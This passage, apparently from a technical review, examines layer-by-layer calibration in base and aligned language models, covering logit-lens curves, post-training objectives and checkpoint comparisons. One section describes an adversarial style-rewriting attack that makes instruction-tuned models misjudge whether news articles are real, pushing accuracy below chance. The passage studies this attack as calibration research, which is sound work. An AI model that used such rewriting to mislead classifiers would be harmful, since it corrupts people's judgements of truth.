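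Joshi and colleagues add a caveat about tasks that depend more on reasoning or judgement than on recall. On four smaller datasets, covering grammar, cause and effect, film reviews and common misconceptions, Phi-2's accuracy kept rising gradually until about layer 28. Rising accuracy can lower ECE without any correction of confidence. If confidence stays at 0.8 while accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the gap between them shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1. On the film reviews, calibration improved steadily without a clear overshoot. On the misconceptions, drawn from TruthfulQA, Phi-2 was persistently underconfident. Llama-3-8B did poorly on most of these datasets, though the late correction reappeared on cause and effect, where its accuracy did improve. The evidence for a separate correction phase therefore comes mostly from multiple-choice knowledge questions.

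### Late correction in instruction-tuned models

Alignment might remove the late fall in confidence. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, looked for this fall in three instruction-tuned models: LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They asked each model whether news articles were real or fake, with the two answers assigned at random to the letters A and B. The articles came from the PolitiFact (90 test articles), LUN (1,500) and GossipCop (1,584) datasets. The models had no training on the task, and the prompts contained no examples.

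The fall was still there. In all nine pairings of model and dataset, accuracy rose and levelled off in the upper layers, confidence overshot it, and the final layers brought confidence back down. The answer emerged around layer 22 in the two 32-layer models and at a similar relative depth in Qwen's 28 layers. The table gives the results at the output, with the last two columns averaged over four sets of rewritten articles:

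| Model and dataset | Accuracy | ECE | Share of accuracy kept after rewriting | Rise in ECE after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, PolitiFact | 0.744 | 0.120 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA-3, LUN | 0.869 | 0.016 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA-3, GossipCop | 0.596 | 0.173 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5, PolitiFact | 0.767 | 0.182 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5, LUN | 0.887 | 0.070 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5, GossipCop | 0.623 | 0.289 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
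| Mistral, PolitiFact | 0.744 | 0.075 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Mistral, LUN | 0.773 | 0.048 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Mistral, GossipCop | 0.585 | 0.176 | 0.69 | 0.23 |

On the original LUN articles, LLaMA-3 finishes with an ECE of 0.016, as low as the best MMLU result for Llama-3-8B, which appears to be untuned. So the late layers of an aligned model can lower its confidence, sometimes to about the right level. This rules out the simplest account, in which the late layers only add overconfidence. On GossipCop, where the models are right only about 60% of the time, they remain very overconfident after the same fall in confidence.

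The rewritten articles test whether the late fall responds to errors. A language model rewrote fake stories in the style of CNN or *The New York Times* and real ones in the style of tabloids such as *The Sun*, while keeping the facts. Accuracy dropped to between 0.56 and 0.69 of its original value, and ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. The most damaging set in each pairing lowered accuracy to between 0.31 and 0.41, significantly worse than guessing.

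Singh and colleagues conclude that the attack breaks the models' self-correction. However, their figures for LLaMA-3 on LUN suggest that the final layers still lower confidence during the attack. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence at the output must lie between 0.85 and 0.89 on the original articles. On the rewritten articles, accuracy is about 0.49 and ECE about 0.34, so average confidence is at most about 0.82. Singh and colleagues report confidence near 0.95 in the upper layers during the attack. If that figure holds for the layers just before the output, the final layers lowered confidence by at least 0.1, although accuracy had fallen by far more. The late drop in confidence may therefore be closer to a routine reduction in scale, which happens to suit ordinary articles, than to a check on whether the answer is right.

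Rewriting alone doesn't cause the damage. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues compared articles with versions in four tones. Objective and neutral versions changed ECE by between −0.03 and +0.10, while sensational and emotional ones raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. But GPT-3.5 wrote all the versions, and its sensational prose may be unusually uniform. Singh and colleagues also point out that they haven't tested whether the sensational versions would hurt the models on other tasks, such as naming an article's topic. Without that control, the result could reflect difficulty with unfamiliar text in general rather than a particular weakness in judging truth.

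### Why vision networks look different

Image classifiers seem to show the opposite pattern. In *Calibration Bottleneck*, Wang and Zhang (2024) studied ResNet and VGG convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 image classes. They froze each trained network, fitted a linear classifier (a probe) to the features at various depths, and measured the probes' ECE. ECE fell from the bottom layers to the middle ones, then rose sharply near the top. The top layers added almost nothing to accuracy, with the probes gaining only 0.14 percentage points between layers 15 and 17 of ResNet-18.

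Wang and Zhang attribute the rise to over-compression, meaning that the top layers discard too much information about the image. When they trained decoders to reconstruct the image from each layer, the reconstruction error jumped in the same top layers where ECE rose. The two also rose and fell together across networks trained with different strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). In another experiment, they froze the top layers progressively during training, from the output downward, so that these layers trained for less time. This largely removed the U shape and lowered the finished classifiers' ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.026 to 0.009 in one network and from 0.027 to 0.011 in another. The freezing experiment is better evidence than the correlation because it ties the higher ECE to the training of particular layers.

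Joshi and colleagues contrast their curves with this result, but the two studies plot different quantities. Wang and Zhang apply temperature scaling to every probe before measuring its ECE, so their U shape describes the error that remains after the best single rescaling of the logits. They call this property calibratability. The curves for Phi-2 show the raw error.

Both patterns could occur in the same network. For example, a middle layer and the output might each be right 75% of the time on a two-option task. If the middle layer gives every answer a confidence of 0.90, its raw ECE is 0.15. Dividing its logits by 2 turns 0.90 into 0.75 and removes the error. If the output gives half its answers a confidence of 0.85 and the other half 0.65, with 75% accuracy in both halves, its raw ECE is 0.10. Temperature scaling can't lower the first group's confidence and raise the second's at the same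 time, and the best fit leaves an ECE of about 0.09. The output is therefore better calibrated than the middle layer by raw ECE but much worse after scaling. If Joshi and colleagues had fitted a temperature at each layer of Phi-2, much of the late peak might have disappeared.

The probes differ as well. The logit lens keeps the margin scale set by the unembedding, whereas a probe trained on correct answers learns its own scale. The choice of probe depends partly on the architecture. A transformer's residual stream has the same number of entries at every layer, so the final unembedding can be applied at every layer. In a ResNet, the features change shape between stages, so the final classifier doesn't fit the earlier ones.

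Training is another possible cause. Wang and Zhang's CIFAR-100 networks made 350 passes over 45,000 labelled images, so the top layers had many chances to learn to separate the training images more cleanly than new ones. Language models usually see most of their pre-training text only a few times. Fine-tuning is closer to the vision case because it can repeat a small dataset. Over-compression might therefore matter more in aligned models than in base ones, but neither layer-by-layer study of language models tests this.

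Some work covers parts of the gap between the two settings. *Layer-Stack Temperature Scaling* (2022) attaches trained probes to intermediate layers of vision networks, including transformers, and combines their outputs with the final one. This gave better calibration than temperature scaling alone, especially when labelled data was scarce. The intermediate layers therefore held useful information about confidence, but the result doesn't show that any one of them is better calibrated than the final layer. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) fits probes at every layer of 12 instruction-tuned language models, calibrates them, and selects the layer with the lowest log loss for each model and dataset. The selected layer may not be the best calibrated on new questions, because log loss also rewards accuracy and the paper computes it on the same data it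 uses to calibrate the probes. Separating the effect of the probe from that of the architecture would require applying both the logit lens and trained probes to the same language models and reporting ECE before and after scaling.

### What the curve of one model leaves open

None of these curves shows what fine-tuning changed. Suppose an aligned model's ECE peaks at 0.42 and falls to 0.15 at the output, close to the 0.167 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B with its chat template. Suppose too that the base model has the same accuracy and an output ECE of 0.03. If the base model's ECE also peaked at 0.42, its late layers reduced ECE by 0.39, compared with 0.27 in the aligned model, so fine-tuning weakened the late correction. If it peaked at 0.30, the late layers reduced ECE by 0.27 in both models, so fine-tuning raised confidence earlier in the network. The aligned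 model's curve is the same in both cases, but a repair would have to target different layers.

Comparing Llama-3-8B from the first study with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct from the second would be an unsound way to fill the gap, because the tasks, prompts and number of options differ, and so, apparently, does the definition of confidence. Singh and colleagues use the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, believing that this matches the earlier paper. In the middle layers that token is often an ordinary word rather than A or B, so accuracy there is near zero instead of at chance, and the ECE describes confidence in something that isn't an answer. When they restricted the choice to the two letters, the ECE at the final layer was within about 0.05 of the whole-vocabulary result on the original articles. They report this comparison only for that layer, so it doesn't show how large the earlier overshoot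 would be with the letters alone.

Both studies also measure confidence from a single token, which is enough when the answer is a letter. But a free-form answer can begin in several ways, so a low probability for "Paris" may only mean that the model is about to write "The capital is Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling whole answers and grouping them by meaning. The logit lens at layer 28 gives only a distribution over the next token, so there are no complete answers to group, and the single-token curves may not apply to ordinary chat.

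ECE and accuracy also don't measure whether the late layers improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. If these layers lowered confidence mainly on wrong answers, AUROC would rise between layer 28 and the output, but neither study reports AUROC. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* gives some reason to doubt that the layers process right and wrong answers very differently. It used the tuned lens to trace the probability of the final answer through the layers of five models on 12 datasets, and found that the trajectories for certain and uncertain outputs largely matched. But the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it could miss a difference that matters for correctness.

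## Base and aligned models compared layer by layer

To see what fine-tuning changed, researchers can put the same questions to a base model and its aligned version and compare the two at every layer. Localising a difference between the outputs then means finding how much of it already exists at each layer. If $H$ is the entropy of a readout (how spread out the distribution is, in nats) averaged over all the questions, the share of the final gap present at layer $l$ is

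$$s(l) = \frac{H^{(l)}_{\text{base}} - H^{(l)}_{\text{aligned}}}{H^{(L)}_{\text{base}} - H^{(L)}_{\text{aligned}}}$$

Suppose two 32-layer models have final entropies of 2.0 and 0.8, a gap of 1.2. If their entropies at layer 16 are 6.0 and 5.7, a quarter of the final gap is present at that layer. If their entropies at layer 28 are 3.0 and 2.4, half of it is present, and the last four layers produce the rest. This share can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, because one layer can widen the gap and a later one can narrow it.

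The calculation needs all the questions, not a sample chosen by final confidence, and a lens that treats the two models alike. It also needs both models' accuracy, because entropy measures only sharpness. Most published pairs consist of a base model and a finished chat model, so the result reflects all of post-training and can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

### Confident errors in five pairs

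Huang and colleagues gave five pairs of models 22,267 factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA, which asks about often obscure people, places and works, and 9,758 from the quiz dataset TriviaQA. Each model chose its most probable next token at every step, and its confidence in an answer was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. A high-confidence error is a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95. The shares in the table were calculated from the published counts.

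| Pair | High-confidence errors, base | High-confidence errors, aligned | Share of high-confidence answers that are wrong, base | Same share, aligned | ECE, base | ECE, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
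| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

High-confidence errors become 10 to 35 times as common after alignment, partly because aligned models give far more answers, including correct ones, a confidence of 0.95 or higher. In Llama 3.1 8B, such answers become 3.9 times as common, and the share of them that are wrong becomes 4.1 times as large. Only the second increase is a failure of calibration. Answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 should be wrong no more than 5% of the time, a standard that all five base models meet but none of the aligned models does. Two annotators checked 500 of the errors and judged 98.6% to be plainly false, so faulty scoring doesn't explain the errors.

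The preprint's numbers conflict with one another, though. The table for both datasets together gives base Mistral 7B an accuracy of 52.3%, but a breakdown by dataset gives it 28.5% on PopQA and 45.1% on TriviaQA. A combined figure can't be higher than both of its parts, and the breakdown implies 35.8%. Alignment lowers Mistral's accuracy to 41.6% in the combined table but raises it on both datasets in the breakdown. Mistral's error counts in the breakdown add up to 63 before alignment and 1,630 after, compared with 97 and 1,366 in the combined table. For Qwen3 8B, the breakdown shows a tenfold increase in errors instead of a 35-fold one. Both versions show at least a tenfold increase in every pair they cover, so the increase looks solid, but its size in any particular model looks uncertain.

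The conflict over accuracy changes what a search through the layers has to explain. In the combined table, Llama 3.1 8B loses 9.7 points of accuracy while its ECE rises by 0.244. If the aligned model is overconfident at every level of confidence, as the reliability plots suggest, about 40% of that rise comes from lost accuracy, which sharpening the output can't explain. In the breakdown, accuracy rises, so higher confidence has to explain all of the extra calibration error. Other studies fit the breakdown better. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found higher accuracy after tuning in all six of their pairs. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares three pairs on question-answering benchmarks and reports that confidence changed and calibration worsened, while accuracy changed only to a limited extent.

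### The chat template and the model's own answers

Aligned models usually receive questions in a chat template, and base models don't. Comparing their layers can therefore mix the effects of the new weights with those of the new prompt. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues also gave three aligned models the bare question, marked only with "Q:" and "A:". The table shows the number of high-confidence errors and how much of the increase over the base model remained without the template.

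| Model | Base | Aligned, chat template | Aligned, bare question | Share of increase remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

In Huang and colleagues' counts, only about half of the increase remains in Mistral, and most of it disappears in the other two models. The counts therefore don't support their claim that the vast majority of the increase is due to the weights.

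The prompts also differed between the base and aligned models, although the paper calls them identical. The base models received two solved examples and an instruction to give only the entity's name, both of which the bare prompt lacks. Without examples, an aligned model may reply in a full sentence, whose less predictable words lower the geometric mean. Some of the missing errors may therefore have fallen below 0.95 only because the answers were longer.

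Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the same plain prompt for the base and aligned models and traced most of the rise in ECE to the weights. ECE can easily disagree with a count of errors made with confidence above 0.95, because the count is sensitive to small shifts near that threshold. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.94 to 0.96 adds one to the count but barely changes ECE. But the template also has a large effect on ECE in some models. In Llama 3.1 8B, only about half of the rise in ECE remained under the plain prompt.

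The chat format also affects how a model rates an answer that is already on the page. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message, and then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. On MMLU, the six tuned models gave an answer in the assistant's turn more confidence on average under all three methods:

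- 16 percentage points more when the researchers read the probability of the word "true"
- 18 points more when the model stated a percentage
- 27 points more when it chose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high"

GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with gaps of 8 to 22 points. Calibration was also worse for answers in the assistant's turn, with ECE 0.10 to 0.26 higher on average in the six open models. A model's confidence in the four options of one question should total 100%. Depending on the method, the total was 198% to 315% with the options in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% with the options in the user's message.

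The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn rather than letting the models choose, so the presentation alone produced the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret the difference as a kind of self-consistency, in which a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

The weights, including the unembedding, are the same under both prompts, so the extra confidence must already be present in the final residual stream. It comes from the tokens that differ between the prompts and could enter at any depth. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured only the outputs. Applying a single lens to both prompts would show where the two residual streams separate, without the difficulty of comparing two sets of weights.

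### The late rise in the margin

Huang and colleagues read the layers by applying the logit lens at the first token of each answer, using only answers with a final confidence of at least 0.95. They took 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from the aligned Mistral 7B, and 500 correct and all 97 wrong ones from its base model. The aligned model's wrong answers also had to recur in repeated sampling.

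The logit margin stayed at or below 0.3 in every group through layer 26 of 32. It then rose above 4 within three layers, while entropy fell to almost zero. Huang and colleagues conclude that overconfidence emerges only in the late layers, starting at about 85% of the network's depth.

They also measured commitment depth, the first layer from which the top token stays the same as the final one. These are the average layers, with the fraction of total depth in brackets:

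| Model and answers | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, wrong | 27.94 (0.873) | 28.36 (0.886) |
| Mistral 7B, correct | 27.19 (0.850) | 27.26 (0.852) |
| Qwen3 8B, wrong | 32.12 (0.892) | 35.34 (0.982) |
| Qwen3 8B, correct | 31.59 (0.878) | 35.35 (0.982) |

The paper acknowledges that the base models show the same late surge in the margin, and the choice of answers makes this almost inevitable. A token with a probability of 0.95 leaves at most 0.05 for the runner-up, so its margin is at least ln 19, or 2.94. If the logit lens gives margins near zero in the middle of the network for almost every answer, each selected answer must gain about 3 points near the end, in base and aligned models alike.

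Alignment changed how many answers make this climb. The selected answers can't show which layers are responsible, because their plots could look the same whether fine-tuning changed the last layers themselves or what those layers receive from earlier ones.

The selection also excludes every answer that loses too much confidence in the last few layers. Joshi et al. and Singh et al. found that average confidence fell over those layers, even in aligned models. Huang et al. would have excluded an answer that drops from 0.97 to 0.80 there, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

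A better test would use the questions on which the two models behave differently. Base Mistral made 97 high-confidence errors and its aligned version made 1,366, so on at least 1,269 questions only the aligned model was confidently wrong. Tracking confidence through the layers of both models on those questions would show where it diverges, and doing so on all 22,267 questions would give the share $s(l)$ without any selection.

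The commitment depths show that the aligned models settle on their answers later than the base models, by 0.4 of a layer for errors in Mistral and by 3.2 layers in Qwen. The figures for the aligned Qwen are odd, because its final token takes the lead only around layer 35 of 36, for correct answers and errors alike, and still ends with an average probability of at least 0.96. The answer may be determined almost entirely in the last two layers, or it may be present earlier in coordinates that the unembedding doesn't read until the end. A tuned lens could have helped distinguish these possibilities, but Huang and colleagues didn't use one.

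They also tracked the correct answer in cases where the aligned model was confidently wrong. When asked which country the Battle of Waterloo was fought in, Qwen3 8B answered France with a confidence of 0.989. The logit lens ranked the token for Belgium second at layer 16 but only 18th just before the output. This looks like late layers overriding a better answer, but it is one of eight selected examples, and a rank at layer 16 means little when the top tokens have nearly equal logits. The correct token ranks first in 4.1% of the base model's confident errors and 3.8% of the aligned model's, so alignment doesn't seem to have introduced the suppression.

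### The difference at layer 16

The appendix of *The Alignment Paradox* reports a difference much earlier in the network, at layer 16, and calls it the primary distinction. Entropy there is far lower in the aligned models than in the base models, with the two averages 2.72 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d = 2.72). If both groups are roughly normally distributed with equal spread, a randomly chosen aligned answer has lower entropy than a randomly chosen base answer about 97% of the time.

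The main text, by contrast, describes entropy as high (above 2 nats) in all groups through layer 26. Both statements can be true because Mistral's vocabulary has 32,768 tokens, which allows entropy of up to 10.4 nats. Averages of 9 nats for the base model and 6 for the aligned one, for example, would both count as high. But a gap like that would mean much of the sharpening happens before the late layers, so the claim that overconfidence arises *strictly* late would be false.

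Cohen's d alone can't show how much of the final gap is already present at an earlier layer, because it divides the difference by the standard deviation across answers. If the standard deviation is 1 nat, a d of 2.72 means a difference of 2.72 nats, which is probably larger than the whole final gap. If the standard deviation is 0.1 nats, the same d means a difference of only 0.27 nats.

The lens may also have created part of the difference. Huang and colleagues' formula in the main text normalises the hidden state before applying the unembedding, but their formula in the appendix doesn't. If the reported entropies and margins come from the unnormalised version, larger residual stream norms in the aligned model could account for some of the gap in both.

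Commitment depth is less likely than entropy to be distorted by missing normalisation, because dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change which token ranks first, though leaving out the normalisation's learned weights could. The finding that the top token settles later in aligned models is therefore more reliable than the entropy difference, which needs to be measured again with normalised states and a shared lens.

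### Later settling under a tuned lens

Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, compared six pairs with both the logit lens and the tuned lens: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Instead of entropy, the study measures how far each layer's distribution is from the same model's final one:

$$\text{KL}\bigl(p^{(l)}\,\|\,p^{(L)}\bigr)$$

In all six pairs, the instruction-tuned model stays farther from its final prediction until later in the network. This agrees with the commitment depths that Huang and colleagues reported, although Zhou measured ordinary token positions in many kinds of text rather than confident answers to factual questions.

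A sharper output could produce this result by itself, because the divergence grows quickly when the final distribution gives almost no probability to tokens that are still likely at an earlier layer. Zhou therefore matched token positions from the two models by their final confidence, entropy and margin. The tuned models were still farther from their outputs in the late layers, by 0.425 nats with the logit lens and 0.762 with the tuned lens. In two further checks that don't use the final distribution, the tuned models changed more from one layer to the next, and their top token changed about 0.2 more times per position before the end.

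The agreement between the lenses makes it less likely that the logit lens created the effect. It doesn't rule out a problem with the tuned lens, since lenses trained separately for the two models may differ in quality. Applying the base model's lens to the aligned model, as Belrose and colleagues tried with LLaMA and Vicuna, would be a useful check.

Later settling doesn't establish that overconfidence arises late, because the divergence doesn't show whether a layer is more or less confident than the output. If the output gives one answer a probability of 0.80 and the other 0.20, a layer that gives each 0.50 is 0.223 nats away, and so is a layer that gives the first answer a probability of 1. The matching also removes the aligned model's extra confidence from the data, so the remaining gap concerns how the two models reached the same final confidence. Zhou didn't measure calibration or accuracy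 by layer, and lists calibration among the things to test next.

The early and late entropy results needn't conflict with this. An aligned model could be sharper than its base at layer 16 and also farther from its own output if its middle layers concentrate probability on tokens that later layers consider unlikely.

The size of the effect depends on the prompt and the text. In one test, Zhou had the tuned model write a continuation in its chat template and then ran the same tokens through both models. The gap in the late layers was 1.181 nats with the template and 0.549 without it. Matching the final distributions reduced these gaps to 0.548 and 0.202.

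The reverse test used continuations written by the base model. The gaps were smaller, at 0.610 and 0.429 nats, and fell to 0.025 and 0.012 after matching, with intervals that include zero. Zhou treats this test as weaker support because the matching was less exact. But once final confidence is equal, the effect may appear mainly on text that an aligned model would write.

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares the activations of Gemma 2 9B with those of its instruction-tuned version. On web text, the two models' activations are similar at corresponding depths throughout the network, but on prompts that test instruction following, they are much less similar in the later layers. A calibration study could therefore find a large difference in the later layers or hardly any, depending on whether its questions look like requests to an assistant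 or like web text.

### Late layers that depend on earlier ones

Zhou tested the late layers more directly in five of the pairs by moving the feed-forward parts of about 40% of the layers from one model to the other. Putting the tuned model's late feed-forward parts into the base model increased the distance from the final prediction by 0.34 nats, while putting in its early or middle parts slightly reduced it. Putting the base model's late parts into the tuned model reduced the distance by 0.51 nats, compared with 0.10 for early parts and 0.23 for middle ones. Random changes of matched size in the late layers had almost no effect.

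A second run of the experiment weakened half of this result. The late transplant into the base model added only 0.07 nats, with an interval that includes zero. The transplant in the other direction still had an effect, at −0.625 nats, but so did one from a window just before the late layers, at −0.384 nats. The late window is also wide, covering layers 19 to 31 in Llama 3.1 8B. The surge that Huang and colleagues describe in Mistral, which also has 32 layers, begins around layer 27.

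In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) tests whether the tuned late layers still work when they receive the base model's hidden states. Zhou splits each network at about 60% of its depth and runs all four combinations of base or tuned early layers with base or tuned late layers. For each combination, Zhou takes the first token where the base and tuned models disagree and measures the logit of the tuned model's choice minus the logit of the base model's choice.

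Across five pairs of base and tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, switching from base to tuned late layers raised this difference by 2.44 logits when the early layers were also tuned, but by only 0.76, less than a third as much, when the early layers came from the base model. The late layers' effect depended on the early layers in every pair, and this dependence remained when the split came much later. When only the last 10% of the layers were switched, the effect was 0.84 logits larger on the tuned model's states than on the base model's.

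Fine-tuning doesn't always produce this pattern. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned on mathematics, the late layers raise the difference on maths prompts by 3.43 logits when applied to the base model's states and 3.28 when applied to its own states. Models that learn the same outputs can also differ in how much their layers contribute. In a controlled experiment, Zhou trained two versions of the same base model to give identical responses, with the format requested either in plain language or through invented codes. The versions trained on the codes depended more on their own early layers than the plain-language versions did, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3 4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B.

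These experiments show why we can't tell from the late surge in the margin where alignment changed the model. If the extra confidence depends on early layers as these token choices do, restoring the base model's early layers could remove much of it, even with every late layer kept as fine-tuned. However, none of the experiments measures confidence in an answer, and the difference between two disputed tokens is not the margin of the top token over all others.

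## Training objectives and successive checkpoints

The training objectives explain why post-training raises confidence, but they don't determine which layers raise it. This is because RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) all score the model's outputs, and many different changes to the weights can produce the same outputs. Checkpoints saved between stages can show when confidence rises. In the best-documented series, nearly half of the increase comes before any preference tuning.

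### The optimum under RLHF

RLHF usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which it starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\text{KL}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rearranging the terms turns the objective into $-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ plus a constant, where

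$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of the first answer start at 1.5. The optimum multiplies them by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, which raises the odds to 11.1 and the probability to 0.92. If the second answer has the higher reward by the same margin, its probability rises to 0.83.

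Whether a confidence of 0.92 is overconfident depends on the reward. If the correct answer always has the higher reward, the optimal policy is always right, so 0.92 is too low. If the answer that sounds more assured has the higher reward, confidence rises just as much, but accuracy may not.

Even a reward model that predicts human choices perfectly can produce too much certainty. Reward models usually treat a reward gap of 1 between two answers as meaning that about 73% of people prefer the first ($1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$). If the reference model is evenly split between the two answers, the optimum matches that 73% only when $\beta$ is 1. It gives the first answer a probability of 88% when $\beta$ is 0.5, and more than 99.99% when $\beta$ is 0.1. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses the term preference collapse for a model favouring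 one of two responses more strongly than people do.

### The slope of the DPO loss

DPO inverts the formula for $\pi^*$ and writes the reward as $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a term that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is then

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r),\qquad \Delta r=\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

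where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Here $\Delta r$ is the implicit reward margin, which measures how far training has moved the model toward the preferred response and away from the rejected one. The slope of the loss with respect to this margin is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\,\Delta r)$. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, its size is 0.05 at a margin of 0, 0.027 at 10 and 0.0007 at 50. The slope shrinks but never reaches zero, so a pair that training already separates still adds a little pressure.

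Huang and colleagues base their explanation of overconfidence on this property, but supervised fine-tuning shares it. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target token's logit is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it also reaches zero only in the limit as $p$ approaches 1. The two losses differ more in how they handle conflicting examples. If 73% of the example responses to a prompt give one answer, supervised fine-tuning settles at a probability of 0.73 for that answer. If 73% of annotators prefer one response, DPO settles at a $\beta\,\Delta r$ of 1. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, that is a margin of 10, which multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 22,000. Preference datasets often have only one label for each pair, in which case DPO has no finite margin at which to settle.

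A growing implicit margin doesn't necessarily raise confidence. The margin sums log-probabilities over whole responses, so a margin of 10 spread over 100 tokens may change each token's probability only slightly. The margin can also grow because the rejected response becomes less likely while the preferred one's probability stays the same.

### Why the objectives don't pick out a layer

In the RLHF example, the logit margin between the two answers rises from 0.41 to 2.41. The probabilities on this question and the objective value are the same whether the extra 2 comes from the last layer, an earlier one or an unembedding 5.9 times as large. Backpropagation sends an error signal to every layer, and how much each layer changes depends on the architecture, optimiser and data as well as the loss.

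Huang and colleagues state a theorem about facts that the reference model doesn't know, for which the preferred and rejected responses start with about equal probability. According to the theorem, the model then lowers its loss "by scaling final unembedding logits". The proof in the appendix shows only that training increases the margin through parameter updates in general, not that it does so by scaling these logits.

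Scaling wouldn't work in the theorem's case, where two single-token answers have equal probability. Their logits are also equal, so multiplying both by the same number leaves the gap at zero. Training would first have to separate them, either by changing the hidden state or by changing the two answers' unembedding rows differently. The proof also assumes that the reference model's entropy is close to its maximum, which is 11.8 nats for Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The paper measures an average of 3.6 nats at the base model's first answer token.

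### Verifiable rewards and low entropy

RLVR gives a correct response a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected reward is the total probability of all correct responses. It doesn't depend on how the model spreads that probability among them. For example, a model that gives two correct solutions a probability of 0.5 each earns the maximum reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* therefore makes too strong a claim when it concludes that, without a term that rewards entropy, every optimum puts all its probability on one correct response.

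The optimum puts no probability on wrong responses. On a maths problem with one correct answer, the model should therefore become certain of the answer, even if it keeps several ways of reaching it. That certainty would be justified on the training problems, but the model is overconfident if it stays just as certain on new problems that it gets wrong. One reason to expect this, given in the paper, is that logits change continuously with the input, so a very large margin on a training problem implies large margins on similar problems, whose correct answers may be different.

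In the most common RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the pressure weakens as a question becomes easy. GRPO samples several responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If six of eight responses are right, each right one gets a weight of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right, every weight is zero and the question adds no further pressure. This happens in about two-thirds of groups when the model is right 95% of the time.

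When *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* applied GRPO to Qwen3 8B, the model's average confidence on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A version of expected calibration error that counts only the overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This increase is about half the rise in confidence, so if few bins were underconfident, accuracy improved enough to match the other half.

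The paper defines confidence as the product of all token probabilities in the response, but a 1,000-token solution would then need an average token probability of about 0.9999 to reach 0.88. The experiment probably used some kind of per-token average instead, which mostly reflects how predictable the wording is. The rise in this average is good evidence of sharpening, but the gap between it and accuracy is hard to interpret.

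### Four checkpoints of Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is an openly documented post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, which released a checkpoint from each stage. Huang and colleagues tested the Llama 3.1 8B version on their factual questions. Entropy and the logit margin are measured from the final output at the first answer token, and the last column is calculated from the published counts and percentages.

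| Stage | First-token entropy (nats) | First-token margin | High-confidence errors | Share of high-confidence answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.625 | 1.256 | 63 | 4.2% |
| Supervised | 2.818 | 1.465 | 258 | 8.0% |
| DPO | 2.150 | 1.776 | 621 | 11.6% |
| Verifiable rewards | 1.936 | 2.024 | 852 | 13.5% |

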